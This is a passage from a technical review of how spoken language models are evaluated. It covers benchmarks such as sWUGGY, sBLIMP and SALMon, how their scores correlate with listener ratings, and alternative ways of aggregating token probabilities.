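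Scoring only the tokens is a sensible way to test vocabulary, but predicting pitch, timing or loudness well does not directly raise the score. Modelling prosody can help only if the prosody so far makes the next token easier to predict, and it can lower the score by taking up capacity in the network.

Flow-SLM has the same limitation for a different reason. The part that produces acoustic detail starts from random noise and moves it step by step toward a plausible sound. It doesn't give an explicit probability, so only the token predictions can be scored.

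Chou and colleagues measured how this acoustic part affects test scores. Without it, a small version of their model scored 68.6 on sWUGGY and 57.8 on sBLIMP. With it, one variant scored 67.5 and 57.0, and another scored 68.3 and 57.1. These drops fit the idea that acoustic prediction takes capacity away from language, but they are small enough that they could be due to chance on the development set used.

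Changing the model's *input* had a much larger effect. Chou and colleagues compared a model that reads tokens with one that reads detailed acoustic vectors, with both predicting the next token:

| Input | Tokens predicted ahead | Next-token loss | sWUGGY | sBLIMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 1 | 3.44 | 69.3 | 55.7 |
| Acoustic vectors | 1 | 2.28 | 63.7 | 52.4 |
| Acoustic vectors | 4 | – | 68.6 | 57.8 |

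The loss is the average negative log-probability of the correct token. A fall from 3.44 to 2.28 means that the typical probability of the correct token rose from about 3% to about 10%. The model became much better at its training task and much worse at both language tests. Chou and colleagues' explanation is that sound changes gradually, so a detailed record of the last moment helps predict the next one without any knowledge of words. Making the model predict four tokens ahead, about a third of a second, reduced the benefit of this shortcut and brought the language scores back up. (The loss for four tokens is an average over harder predictions, so it isn't comparable with the others.)

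Something similar may explain the odd result in Chen and colleagues' experiments, where putting more weight on token prediction lowered the sWUGGY score. Their transformer also takes detailed acoustic features as input and predicts only one step ahead.

Paired tests can measure prosody if the pairs differ in prosody, but sWUGGY and sBLIMP contain no such pairs. SALMon, another benchmark that Chou and colleagues used, includes pairs in which the same words are spoken in a fitting and an unfitting tone of voice, such as "I am sad" spoken sadly or not. The small version of Flow-SLM scored the fitting version higher in 60.0% of pairs, compared with 51.5% for TWIST, a token-only model of similar size.

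### One recording or every way of saying a word

Hopton and colleagues have a more basic objection. Every recording of "brick" becomes a somewhat different string of tokens, with its own probability. The probability of the *word* is the total over all the ways of saying it:

P(word) = Σ p(s), over every token string s that a listener would hear as that word

The paired tests compare one recording with another instead of comparing these totals. An invented example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose that there are only two voices in the world, and that a model assigns these probabilities:

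| | Voice A | Voice B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "brick" | 0.0060 | 0.0010 | 0.0070 |
| "blick" | 0.0004 | 0.0015 | 0.0019 |

The model gets the pair right with voice A but wrong with voice B, even though it gives "brick" almost four times as much probability overall as the other item. In sWUGGY, four voices read each test item. This helps, but averaging the verdicts isn't the same as adding the probabilities. In this example, the average verdict is 50%, which is no better than guessing. In the sBLIMP test set, the sentences are divided among the four voices, so each sentence has only one reading.

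Real words have far too many possible renderings to add up, so Hopton and colleagues estimate the total by *importance sampling*. Generating speech from the model itself and waiting for the right word would take forever. Instead, they have a text-to-speech system read each sentence 500 times in varied voices. Alignment software cuts the readings into words, and a speech recogniser checks that the right words came out. The estimate is then

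P(word) ≈ (1/N) × Σ p(sᵢ) / q(sᵢ)

where N is 500, p is the probability from the speech model and q is the probability that the synthesiser would produce that rendering. Renderings that the recogniser transcribes wrongly count as zero. Dividing by q corrects for the synthesiser's preferences. In the example, suppose that the synthesiser uses voice A for "brick" 80% of the time. A reading in voice A contributes 0.0060 / 0.8 = 0.0075 and one in voice B contributes 0.0010 / 0.2 = 0.0050. Over many readings, the average is 0.8 × 0.0075 + 0.2 × 0.0050 = 0.0070, the correct total.

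For a word in the middle of a sentence, the method estimates the probability of the sentence through that word, then divides it by the probability of the sentence through the previous word.

### A test with listeners' pupils

Hopton and colleagues used pupil size, which increases with mental effort, to test which kind of probability better reflects human listening. The data came from an earlier study in which people listened to sentences and repeated them. Some sentences had predictable endings ("The doctor prescribes the drug") and others didn't ("Bill might discuss the foam"). Hopton and colleagues analysed data from 21 listeners with normal hearing and 162 sentences.

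Their measure of unexpectedness is *surprisal*, the negative logarithm of a word's probability. For each of four speech models, they calculated one version from the recording that people heard and another from the 500 synthetic renderings. They then tested how much each version improved predictions of pupil size on sentences left out of the fitting, assuming a delay of one second between a word and the pupil's response. The figures are average gains in log-likelihood per measurement:

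| Speech model | 500 renderings | Recording heard | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSLM | 0.0041 | −0.0004 | 0.0045 (0.0029 to 0.0061) |
| SpiRit-LM | 0.0018 | −0.0031 | 0.0049 (0.0032 to 0.0066) |
| Llama-Mimi, 1.3 billion | 0.0018 | 0.0006 | 0.0012 (−0.0002 to 0.0026) |
| Llama-Mimi, 8 billion | 0.0029 | 0.0009 | 0.0019 (0.0006 to 0.0032) |

The version based on many renderings did better for all four models, although the interval for the smaller Llama-Mimi barely includes zero. The effects are tiny. If the errors are normally distributed, the largest gain in the second column corresponds to a drop of about 0.8% in the unexplained variance of pupil size.

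More seriously, the estimator failed to produce a value for 18% to 34% of the words, depending on the speech model. When Hopton and colleagues added the time elapsed in the sentence to their statistical model, no version of surprisal significantly improved its predictions, including surprisal from the text model GPT-2. Surprisal may have been a proxy for a word's position in the sentence. So the experiment offers only slight evidence that listeners respond to the total and not to the particular recording.

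Hopton and colleagues question the *construct validity* of the paired tests, sWUGGY and sBLIMP, meaning whether they measure what researchers take them to measure. The tests are supposed to measure knowledge of words and grammar, but because of how the models work, the probabilities they compare also reflect the voice, the prosody and the recording. This objection doesn't depend on pupils. However, Hopton and colleagues did not re-score either benchmark with their method, so they don't show how many verdicts would change.

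If voices shift the probabilities at random, the errors pull every model's score toward 50% and mostly cancel when researchers compare two similar models on thousands of pairs. A shift that affects some models more than others would be a bigger problem. In the controlled comparison, learned features carried much more information about the speaker than tokens did. A model that uses those features may therefore be more sensitive to an unnatural synthetic voice, and it could score lower on sWUGGY even if it has learned just as many words. That would help explain the disagreement with listeners, but nobody has tested it.

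### Possible giveaways in the non-words

A speech synthesiser is trained on recordings of real words, so its rhythm or melody may be slightly wrong when it reads a made-up word like "blick". A language model sensitive to such details could assign "blick" a lower probability than "brick", and so get the pair right, without having learned the word "brick".

Chen and colleagues suggested this after removing the semantic tokens from their model, leaving only the learned features. These smaller models trained on LibriSpeech:

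| What the model predicts | sWUGGY | sBLIMP | Characters wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens only | 67.32 | 52.46 | 5.40 |
| Tokens and 4 features | 65.96 | 51.40 | 5.43 |
| 4 features only | 69.33 | 51.85 | 13.02 |
| 16 features only | 73.49 | 51.69 | 7.80 |

Without tokens, speech rebuilt from the representation had more than twice as many character errors, yet the vocabulary score, sWUGGY, rose by 3.37 points. This suggests that sWUGGY depends on more than recognising which sounds make up a word, since blurring those sounds should otherwise have lowered the score.

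This comparison is imperfect. The features-only model trained for 400,000 steps, while the model with tokens trained for only 100,000 because the token models began to overfit. The scores also use different probabilities, since a model without tokens produces only feature probabilities. Increasing the features from 4 to 16 made the speech much clearer and raised the sWUGGY score by another 4 points, which suggests that phonetic detail still helps.

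One of Chen and colleagues' own observations counts against the giveaway theory. In the full model, adding the feature probabilities to the token probabilities slightly lowered the score. If the features had picked up strong clues about synthetic non-words, the score should have gone up. Ungrammatical sentences contain only real words, so the theory predicts no benefit on the grammar test, and there was almost none. But this result doesn't settle the matter, because none of these small models did much better than guessing on grammar.

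Nguyen and colleagues developed an automatic pronunciation check on a sample of 100 pairs, with feedback from a native speaker. It should catch mispronounced non-words, but it works on spellings and phonetic symbols, so it can't catch an odd melody. There is some evidence that synthesisers handle unfamiliar strings badly. *Human-like Linguistic Biases in Neural Speech Models* (2024) reports that Google's text-to-speech service tended to read non-words starting with "tl" and "sr" letter by letter. Google's service also produced the sWUGGY non-words, but these follow English sound patterns, so failures this obvious are unlikely.

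The direct test is to have people record the items. *Hearing is Believing?* (2026), a study of whether audio models give in to a user's mistaken opinions, includes this test for a different benchmark. Three people recorded 100 maths questions that the benchmark normally presents in a synthetic voice. GPT-4o Mini scored 95% with the synthetic voice and 95%, 95% and 97% with the three people. Qwen2-Audio scored 47% with the synthetic voice and 49%, 51% and 47% with the people. The synthetic voice made no clear difference, but maths questions consist of ordinary words, which synthesisers handle well.

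No one seems to have done this for sWUGGY. It would need some care, because people also hesitate over words they've never seen. Two cheaper checks don't need new recordings:

- Train a small classifier to tell the words from the non-words using only pitch, loudness and timing. If it does better than chance on new pairs, the recordings contain cues that have nothing to do with vocabulary.
- Test models trained only on LibriSpeech on the half of sWUGGY whose real words never occur there. The models can't have learned those words, so a score above 50% would have to come from familiar word parts, such as common endings, or from giveaways.

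### Evidence that the tests do measure language

Despite these problems, sWUGGY scores behave much as a measure of vocabulary should. Nguyen and colleagues' best baseline did better on frequent words than on rare ones, as expected if it had learned words by hearing them. If it were only detecting flaws in the synthesis of the non-words, there would be no obvious reason for its accuracy to depend on how often the matching real words occur in audiobooks. The baseline also did better on longer words. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a short non-word such as "tup" could still be the start of "tuple" or "tupperware", while "rhanoceros" stops matching any real word early on.

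Nguyen and colleagues matched the pairs in sWUGGY so that common sound patterns alone would not give the answer. The test therefore measures more than knowledge of which sound sequences a language allows, although *Scaling Open Discrete Audio Foundation Models* (2026) describes it as a test of this phonotactic knowledge.

Low sBLIMP scores are harder to interpret. Nguyen and colleagues found that a model with no grammar, which only counts how often each word occurs, scored 54.4% on the development set. It scored 75% on one family of patterns, sentences in which a word such as "what" is moved from its usual position. Two of the four speech baselines scored below 54% overall. Today's best model scores 72.9%, well above what word counts can achieve, but differences between models in the low fifties may have little to do with grammar.

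LongTail-Swap, a newer test that Higuchi and colleagues adapted for speech, avoids much of this. A language model writes two good sentences, such as "The cat is sleeping on the mat" and "The boat is sailing on the sea", and swapping their two key words produces two bad ones. Each key word appears once in a good sentence and once in a bad one, so its frequency or an odd synthetic pronunciation is unlikely to affect the result.

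On sBLIMP, the 1.2-billion-parameter GSLM2 is level with a text model trained on transcripts of the same audiobooks. But on the part of LongTail-Swap that tests agreement, as in "the strategist analyzes", GSLM2 scores 69.9 and the text model 85.4. Some of that gap may come from the synthetic voice, since only GSLM2 is given the sentences as audio. Even so, models that score equally on sBLIMP can differ in how well they handle grammar.

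The paired tests also take little enough computation to run on every version of a model during development, and they can show which kinds of words or grammatical patterns the model gets wrong more often.

Models that score higher on the tests can also generate better speech. Higuchi and colleagues trained three related speech models at each of three sizes. At every size, the models ranked in the same order on sWUGGY, sBLIMP, ASR perplexity and a language model's grades for the transcripts. At the largest size, the best of the three received an average grade of 3.05 out of 5 and the weakest received 2.78. The text model did not fit this pattern, because it had the highest sWUGGY score at that size but received a grade of only 2.87 for its continuations.

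## Correlations between automatic scores and ratings across systems

In Higuchi and colleagues' comparison, a language model graded transcripts, so the grades can't establish whether human ratings would agree with sWUGGY scores. A more direct check is to correlate automatic scores with listeners' ratings for the same systems. Lakhotia and colleagues did this in the original GSLM study, found high correlations, and recommended the probability tests as a quick way to choose between models. For sWUGGY, though, the high correlation depends on three systems that had learned few words or none.

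### Nine versions of GSLM

The nine systems pair each of three encoders (HuBERT, CPC and wav2vec 2.0) with tokens from 50, 100 or 200 clusters. All three encoders learn from audio without transcripts. The transformer and the speech synthesiser had the same design in every system.

In one of two listening tasks, each system turned real recordings into tokens and back, and people rated how intelligible the result was. A speech recogniser also transcribed the result, which gave a phone error rate, the share of speech sounds it got wrong. The task covered twelve systems, including three simple baselines. The error rates and human ratings correlated at 0.95 to 0.99 when both came from the same source of recordings, and at 0.79 to 0.96 when they came from different sources.

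In the other task, the nine systems generated new speech, with and without a three-second prompt, and listeners rated its meaningfulness (M-MOS). ASR perplexity had a correlation of 0.92 with these ratings. (All correlations here have their signs arranged so that a positive number means agreement.) These are the probability tests and the ratings, with the published error rates converted to accuracies:

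| Encoder | Clusters | sWUGGY | sBLIMP | M-MOS, unprompted | M-MOS, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPC | 50 | 67.8 | 54.6 | 3.31 | 3.61 |
| CPC | 100 | 68.3 | 55.7 | 3.65 | 3.65 |
| CPC | 200 | 62.6 | 54.8 | 3.58 | 3.67 |
| HuBERT | 50 | 67.1 | 55.9 | 3.53 | 3.00 |
| HuBERT | 100 | 68.7 | 57.1 | 3.95 | 3.53 |
| HuBERT | 200 | 63.5 | 53.0 | 4.01 | 4.32 |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 50 | 48.1 | 54.3 | 2.26 | 1.91 |
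| wav2vec 2.0 | 100 | 49.8 | 54.0 | 2.28 | 1.92 |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 200 | 55.3 | 54.3 | 2.64 | 3.04 |

Across all nine systems, sWUGGY has a correlation of 0.90 with unprompted M-MOS and 0.81 with prompted M-MOS (both figures are in the paper's appendix). But two of the wav2vec systems score about 50% on sWUGGY, no better than guessing, and the third is not far above. Listeners also gave these three the lowest unprompted ratings, and a researcher choosing between models would rarely need a test to reject them.

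Choosing among the six systems that basically work is the harder and more useful job. Lakhotia and colleagues don't report correlations for those six, but their tables contain the numbers needed to calculate them. The six-system columns in the table below are new calculations, as are the nine-system figures for ASR perplexity and phone error.

| Automatic score | Unprompted, nine systems | Unprompted, six | Prompted, nine systems | Prompted, six |
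|---|---|---|---|---|
| sWUGGY | 0.90 | −0.19 | 0.81 | −0.52 |
| sBLIMP | 0.37 | −0.05 | 0.07 | −0.74 |
| ASR perplexity | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.65 |
| Phone error on rebuilt speech | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.75 |

Without wav2vec, the sWUGGY correlation disappears for unprompted speech and turns negative for prompted speech. The sBLIMP correlation is low with or without wav2vec, which is unsurprising because Lakhotia and colleagues found sBLIMP scores too close to chance to include in their main evaluation.

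### Why dropping three systems matters so much

Statisticians call this *range restriction*. A correlation compares the variation that the automatic score explains with the scatter it leaves unexplained. Suppose that ratings follow a straight line plus some scatter. Then

r = b × s / √(b² × s² + e²)

where b is the slope of the line, s is the standard deviation of the automatic scores and e is the standard deviation of the scatter. If the systems become more alike, s shrinks while e stays the same, and r falls even though the automatic score is exactly as good as before. The same thing happens with height and basketball. Height matters a great deal in the general population and much less among professionals, nearly all of whom are tall.

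Removing wav2vec reduces the standard deviation of the sWUGGY scores from 8.1 points to 2.6. The range-restriction formula predicts that this would lower the unprompted correlation from 0.90 to about 0.56, and the prompted one from 0.81 to about 0.40, if the relationship were the same across the full range of scores. The smaller spread therefore accounts for some of the drop, but the actual correlations are lower still, at −0.19 and −0.52.

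With only six systems, chance could explain why these correlations are lower than predicted. The 95% intervals run from −0.87 to 0.73 around −0.19 and from −0.94 to 0.51 around −0.52, and both include the predicted values. A correlation over six points has to be above about 0.81 or below about −0.81 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, and even the −0.74 for sBLIMP falls short of that. The six systems are also two encoders with three settings each, so they provide less information than six unrelated designs would.

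The ratings are also noisy. The published intervals for unprompted speech average ±0.29, so two systems need to differ by about 0.41 before the gap is convincing, and only five of the fifteen possible pairs differ by that much.

The six systems are therefore no evidence that sWUGGY ranks models backwards, since they are compatible with a moderate positive relationship, a negative one, or none. But the recalculation removes the support that the 0.90 correlation seemed to give for using sWUGGY to choose between reasonably good models. That correlation mostly reflects people's dislike of the babble produced by a model with no vocabulary. The top two sWUGGY scores in Chen and colleagues' comparison differed by 1 point, which is far too small a gap to interpret using this correlation. Researchers who check automatic metrics for machine translation have to watch for the same effect.

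The appendix also reports correlations for ABX, which tests whether an encoder keeps different speech sounds apart and doesn't involve the language model. Across the nine systems, ABX had a correlation of 0.94 with unprompted M-MOS and 0.88 with prompted M-MOS, slightly better than sWUGGY. Since ABX predicts meaningfulness this well without testing knowledge of words, the nine-system correlations can't be good evidence that listeners respond to vocabulary. A bad encoder harms every later stage, so any reasonable test of any part of the system will detect it.

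### Higher ratings with lower test scores

Automatic scores and listener ratings disagree on the two best HuBERT systems. Going from 100 to 200 clusters lowers sWUGGY from 68.7 to 63.5 and sBLIMP from 57.1 to 53.0, but listeners rated the 200-cluster system higher, by 0.06 for unprompted speech and 0.79 for prompted speech. Its prompted score of 4.32 matched that of real text read by a synthesiser.

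There is essentially no difference for unprompted speech. The difference for prompted speech is just short of convincing, because the intervals are so wide that a gap of about 0.86 would be needed. Lakhotia and colleagues also collected preliminary ratings at three temperatures. With a prompt, the 200-cluster system was ahead by 0.46 at the low temperature and 0.52 at the middle one, but behind by 0.10 at the high one. Without a prompt, it was slightly behind at all three. So the preference may well be real, but only for prompted speech at the low and middle temperatures.

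Lakhotia and colleagues noticed that their raters tended to prefer systems with more clusters than the ones that scored best automatically. They suggest that people "cannot fully dissociate their judgment of meaning from their judgment of intelligibility". More clusters do make GSLM's speech clearer. On rebuilt LibriSpeech recordings, the phone error rate is 13.2% for the system with fewer clusters and 11.1% for the one with more, and listeners who transcribed the speech also made slightly fewer mistakes with the latter.

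The last row of the correlation table supports this suggestion. Phone error on rebuilt speech involves no language modelling, because the words come from a human reader. Yet across the six working systems it correlates with M-MOS at 0.91 without a prompt and 0.75 with one, while the vocabulary and grammar tests don't correlate with M-MOS at all. The correlations fall to 0.62 and 0.71 when the phone errors come from the other recordings, LJ Speech. All of these correlations rest on six points, chosen after seeing the data, so they should count only as a hint.

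If the hint is right, it fits Chen and colleagues' explanation for the lower ratings of their token-only model. It would also result partly from asking the GSLM raters about naturalness and meaning together, since speech that is hard to make out does not sound very natural.

The preliminary round also shows how much temperature alone can change the ratings. Prompted speech from the 200-cluster HuBERT system scored 4.36 at the low temperature and 2.71 at the high one, a difference of 1.65 points, which is larger than the spread of prompted ratings among the six working systems.

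For the main ratings, Lakhotia and colleagues chose a separate temperature for each system, picking the one whose continuations shared the most words and word pairs with the real continuations. This rule is sensible, but a system that happened to get a worse temperature would be rated lower for a reason unrelated to the quality of its language model.

### More versions of GSLM, all of them clear

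A group in Tokyo has since produced both kinds of score for a larger family of GSLM systems, in two separate papers. In *Exploring the Effect of Segmentation and Vocabulary Size on Speech Tokenization*, Kando, Miyao and Takamichi (2025) varied how much audio each token covers, from 20 to 280 milliseconds, and the number of clusters, from 128 to 16,384. They trained a model three times for each of the 64 combinations and tested it on sWUGGY, sBLIMP and three other paired tests. The best results were mostly near 80 milliseconds with thousands of clusters, but the differences were small. Averaged over the five tests, the best 80-millisecond setting scored 67% and the best conventional 20-millisecond setting 65%. sBLIMP scores were close to chance in almost every setting.

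In *On the Effect of Segmentation Width and Cluster Size on Speech Resynthesis*, Kando, Nakata and colleagues (2026) then had systems with the same token settings continue speech, and asked people to rate the meaningfulness of the results from 21 of them. Ten people rated each of the 50 samples from each system. This time, they rated the 20-millisecond settings highest.

The probability tests favour longer tokens and the listeners favour shorter ones, but the evidence for the listeners' preference is mixed. The top 20-millisecond settings weren't significantly better than several 40-millisecond ones. In a separate test, people heard two continuations and picked the more meaningful. They chose the system with 20-millisecond tokens and 256 clusters over one with 80-millisecond tokens and 4,096 clusters only 55.8% of the time, which is well within what chance would produce with 120 judgments.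 The same 20-millisecond system clearly beat one with 120-millisecond tokens, winning 61.7% of the time.

Neither paper calculates the correlation between sWUGGY and M-MOS. The 2026 paper does calculate one for ASR perplexity, and finds a rank correlation of only 0.105 in the expected direction, compared with 0.92 for the same measure in the GSLM study.

Range restriction is again part of the explanation, this time by design. The team asked for ratings only of systems whose rebuilt speech was already clear, with fewer than 5% of words wrong and high predicted naturalness. These criteria excluded any system like the wav2vec ones.

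The two numbers also almost certainly describe different things. Kando and colleagues mark 0.105 as statistically significant. A correlation would have to reach about 0.43 to be significant over 21 systems, but only 0.06 over 1,050 individual samples, so they must have correlated samples. A single sample has a noisy rating and a noisy perplexity, and averaging 50 or 100 samples per system cancels much of that noise. An automatic score can therefore be nearly useless for deciding which of two clips is better and still rank systems well, so a high system-level correlation is no reason to trust the score on an individual clip.

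Automatic scores and listener ratings improved together in at least one recent case. In *Align-SLM*, Lin, Shivakumar and colleagues (2024) further trained an existing 1.3-billion-parameter speech model on preferences about its own continuations. Its best version rose from 71.8 to 72.7 on sWUGGY and from 56.8 to 59.8 on sBLIMP, and they also report better meaningfulness ratings from listeners. The training targeted the wording and left the tokens and decoder unchanged, so there was little to make the scores and ratings diverge.

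### SALMon, a test of everything except the words

SALMon, the benchmark on which Flow-SLM beat TWIST at matching tone of voice to words, also covers other properties of sound. Maimon, Roth and Adi (2024), in *Salmon*, designed six of its tasks to test *consistency*. Each pair starts with a recording in which nothing odd happens. In the other recording, one attribute changes partway through while the words stay the same. The attribute can be:

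- the speaker, or in an easier version the speaker's gender
- the emotion, for example from happy to sad or whispered
- the background noise, either to a different kind of noise or to another example of the same kind
- the echo of the room

The scoring works as it does on sWUGGY, with the unaltered recording as the right answer. People who had to say which recording was more likely scored between 83% and 99%, depending on the task. (Speech models do barely better than guessing on the other two tasks, which involve matching emotion or background noise to the words.)

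A high sWUGGY score doesn't imply a high SALMon score. Of the speech models that Maimon and colleagues tested on sWUGGY, the 7-billion-parameter version of TWIST scored highest, with 82.8, but it scored only 71.0 on SALMon's speaker consistency task. The expressive version of SpiRit-LM, which has extra tokens for pitch and style, had the lowest sWUGGY score, 72.7, but scored 81.0 on speaker consistency. The survey *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* (2025) notes that such tests cover complementary abilities, and that results on one need not correlate with results on another.

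SALMon tests voice and sound quality, so it should be more likely to agree with listeners about them. In *On the Fallacy of Global Token Perplexity in Spoken Language Model Evaluation*, Hsu, Tseng and colleagues (2026) checked whether it does and whether adding up the probabilities differently would improve the agreement.

### Four ways to add up the probabilities

The standard score is the mean log-probability per token, as on sWUGGY, with the sign reversed. For a recording with tokens x₁ to x_T,

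global = −(1/T) × Σ log p(xₜ | past)

Lower is better, since the minus sign turns improbable tokens into large costs. Hsu and colleagues plotted these costs over time and found that, in the models that do well on SALMon, a change of voice or background causes a short spike just after the change. The rest of the recording adds costs that have nothing to do with the change, and these can swamp the spike. They tried three remedies, with a window of half a second (δ tokens):

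windowed = the highest average cost in any stretch of δ tokens

localised = −(1/δ) × Σ log p(xₜ | past), over the first δ tokens after the change

normalised = −(1/n) × Σ log [ p(xₜ | past) / p(xₜ | past since the change) ], over the n tokens after the change

The normalised score measures how much the opening of the recording helps the model predict the rest. It compares the probability the model assigns to each later token with and without the opening. Tokens that are improbable either way, such as those for an unusual word, have little effect on the score.

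This invented pair has four tokens before the change, six after it and a window of two. The numbers are negative log probabilities, −log p.

| Recording | Opening | Rest, after hearing the opening | Rest, without the opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same voice | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2, 2, 3.5, 3, 2.5, 3 | 3, 2.5, 3.5, 3, 2.5, 3 |
| Voice changes | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 4, 3, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2.5, 2.5, 2, 2, 2, 2 |

The second speaker happens to be easier to predict, apart from the surprise at the start. That is enough to mislead the global score:

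| Score | Same voice | Voice changes | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | 2.40 | 2.30 | wrong |
| Windowed | 3.25 | 3.50 | right |
| Localised | 2.00 | 3.50 | right |
| Normalised | −0.25 | 0.33 | right |

Computing localised and normalised scores requires knowing where the change happens. On SALMon, this point is easy to find because both recordings in a pair share the same opening. The windowed score can be computed without it.

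### How well the SALMon scores match listeners

For the human ratings, each model generated 50 continuations of SALMon prompts, and five people rated each continuation from 1 to 5. They were told to judge only how similar it was to the prompt on one named attribute, such as the speaker's voice. These ratings are therefore neither M-MOS nor N-MOS, and a nonsensical continuation in the right voice could deserve a 5.

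Hsu and colleagues also tried evaluating the generated speech automatically. They used networks that turn each recording into an *embedding*, a list of numbers, so that recordings with similar voices or similar background noises have embeddings that are close together. A generated continuation counts as correct if its embedding is closer to that of the real continuation than to that of the altered one.

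They then compared each automatic score with the ratings for seven models. Dashes mark combinations for which they give no figure in the text.

| Automatic score | Pearson | Spearman | Kendall, average of six tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.444 |
| Windowed | – | – | 0.502 |
| Localised | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.400 |
| Normalised | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.480 |
| Localised and normalised | – | – | 0.277 |
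| Embedding judge | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.674 |

Judged by Pearson correlation, the new scores are a clear improvement, and Hsu and colleagues recommend normalised likelihood over global likelihood, but the other evidence is less encouraging.

The Pearson and Spearman correlations are calculated over 42 points, one for each of seven models on each of six tasks. Some tasks are harder than others for nearly every model, and ratings for background noise, for example, are mostly below 2. A score can therefore correlate well with ratings by tracking which tasks are hard, which doesn't help in choosing a model. Averaging each model's results over the six tasks first removes this effect. Recalculating the correlations this way from the published tables gives both the global score and the normalised score a Pearson correlation of 0.76 with listeners' ratings.

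The Kendall column avoids the same problem by ranking the models within each task. Kendall's correlation takes every pair of models, counts how often the two rankings agree on which is better, and subtracts how often they disagree:

τ = (agreements − disagreements) / number of pairs

Seven models make 21 pairs, so reversing the order of one pair changes τ by about 0.095. Normalised likelihood scores 0.480 against 0.444 for global likelihood, a difference of roughly two reversed pairs out of 126 across the six tasks. The localised score is slightly worse than the global one, and combining localising with normalising is much worse. On speaker consistency, where focusing on a sudden change would be expected to help most, localising lowers the correlation from 0.333 to 0.048. Only the embedding judge is clearly ahead, and it has the advantage of being applied to the speech that people rated.

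The seven models also provide fewer than seven independent comparisons, because their average ratings fall into two groups. GSLM, TWIST, pGSLM and the expressive SpiRit-LM, which all use HuBERT tokens, score between 1.7 and 2.0. Llama-Mimi and the two versions of Flow-SLM, which use a codec that keeps more acoustic detail, all score about 3.3. Any measure that separates these groups will correlate highly with the ratings, even if it ranks the models within each group wrongly. This is the same problem as with wav2vec. Hsu and colleagues also devised several scores and compared them on the same small set of models, which tends to inflate the best score's correlation.

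### Recognising a voice and producing one

Results for individual models are more informative than the correlations. The expressive SpiRit-LM scores 81.5 on speaker consistency by global likelihood, one of the best results, but listeners rated its continuations 1.98 out of 5 for matching the speaker. The model can detect a change of voice, but its decoder can't reproduce the prompt's voice. When Hsu and colleagues used it only to rebuild real recordings from tokens, it scored 53% for speaker with the embedding judge, close to chance, so the voice was lost before the language model generated anything.

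TASTE, an eighth model that listeners rated but the correlations for likelihood leave out, is the opposite case:

| Model | Speaker test, global likelihood | Speaker similarity, listeners |
|---|---|---|
| TWIST, 1.3 billion | 69.0 | 2.04 |
| TASTE | 69.5 | 4.37 |
| SpiRit-LM, expressive | 81.5 | 1.98 |
| Flow-SLM, 1 billion | 77.0 | 4.21 |
| Llama-Mimi | 85.5 | 4.14 |

TASTE and TWIST score the same on the automatic test, but listeners rate them more than two points apart on a five-point scale. TASTE's decoder receives a separate description of the speaker's voice, so its tokens don't need to encode the voice, and no way of averaging their probabilities could capture it. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend judging such systems by the audio they generate.

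Chou and colleagues found a similar pattern when they automatically measured how closely the voice in a continuation matched the voice in its prompt. The expressive SpiRit-LM scored 0.11 and the 1.3-billion-parameter TWIST scored 0.09, compared with 0.43 for Flow-SLM and 0.66 for real recordings.

Hsu and colleagues offer another explanation for the HuBERT models. A likelihood score can combine faint evidence of a change from the whole recording, while a model generating speech has to get the voice right from the start. This may contribute, but the failure on rebuilt recordings is a simpler explanation and seems enough to account for most of the gap.

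### A ten-point gain with no change to the model

The choice of formula strongly affects absolute scores. Averaged over the six tasks, Llama-Mimi scores 80.92 with global likelihood and 90.42 with the normalised version, while human listeners average about 92. By changing the formula, Hsu and colleagues closed about 84% of the gap between the best model and people, and they call the result a new state of the art.

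The higher figure may well be a fairer measure of what the network can detect. If the model detects a change of voice but the global average hides it, the global average underestimates the model. But a score of 90.42 doesn't mean that the model's speech is near-human. On room echo, Llama-Mimi's normalised score is 98.5%, above the human 94.4%, yet listeners rated its continuations 3.11 out of 5 for matching the room. For background noise, they rated it about 2.2, while the normalised scores are 73.5% and 87.0%. Hsu and colleagues also listened to samples and found substantial room for improvement.

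They limit their argument to acoustic consistency. For meaning, they expect the global score to remain "the most appropriate approach", because a sentence's grammar and sense can depend on words too far apart to fit in a half-second window. They did not test the new formulas on sWUGGY or sBLIMP, or compare their scores with ratings of meaningfulness.

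## How prosody changes what listeners understand and how they rate it

If odd prosody lowered the token-only model's ratings, as Chen and colleagues proposed, then changing a model's prosody without changing its wording should change how meaningful listeners find its speech. The earlier paper *Text-Free Prosody-Aware Generative Spoken Language Modeling* (Kharitonov, Lee and colleagues, 2021) came close to testing this. It extended GSLM to predict pitch and timing as well as tokens. Two versions of the resulting system, pGSLM, did equally well on an automatic test of wording but generated prosody differently. Listeners rated one 3.80 for meaningfulness and the other 3.36.

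### Similar wording, different pitch and timing

pGSLM uses HuBERT tokens from 100 clusters and merges repeats. For each merged token, it also records how long the sound lasted and its average pitch, measured relative to the speaker's own average:

relative pitch = log(f / f̄)

Here f is the pitch of the sound and f̄ is the speaker's average pitch. A value of 0.1 means the pitch is about 10% above average, whether the voice is high or low. A transformer predicts all three streams, and a vocoder turns them into audio.

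The two versions, numbered 9 and 10 in the paper, predict durations and pitches but take only tokens as input, so a strange melody can't affect which token comes next. Model 9 predicts a single value for each pitch and duration, and sampling adds a little noise. Model 10 divides the possible values into 32 ranges, gives each range a probability and draws one at random.

Suppose the next syllable could equally well be high or low. Model 9 predicts a pitch in between, and its pitch varies only half as much as in real speech (a standard deviation of 0.081 compared with 0.163). Model 10 samples either a high or a low pitch, which gives it a nearly natural standard deviation of 0.147. But its earlier pitch values aren't part of its input, so its pitch may jump up and down within a phrase. Kharitonov and colleagues attribute its poor ratings to this, because model 12, which samples the same way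 but does take its earlier values as input, was rated much better.

| Speech | Sees prosody | How it chooses prosody | Word overlap | Sound quality | M-MOS | Prosody rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt recordings | – | – | 0.943 | 3.21 ± 0.09 | 3.95 ± 0.32 | 3.87 ± 0.45 |
| Model 9 | no | single value | 0.488 | 3.16 ± 0.19 | 3.80 ± 0.25 | 3.69 ± 0.42 |
| Model 10 | no | random draw | 0.489 | 2.66 ± 0.18 | 3.36 ± 0.40 | 3.15 ± 0.52 |
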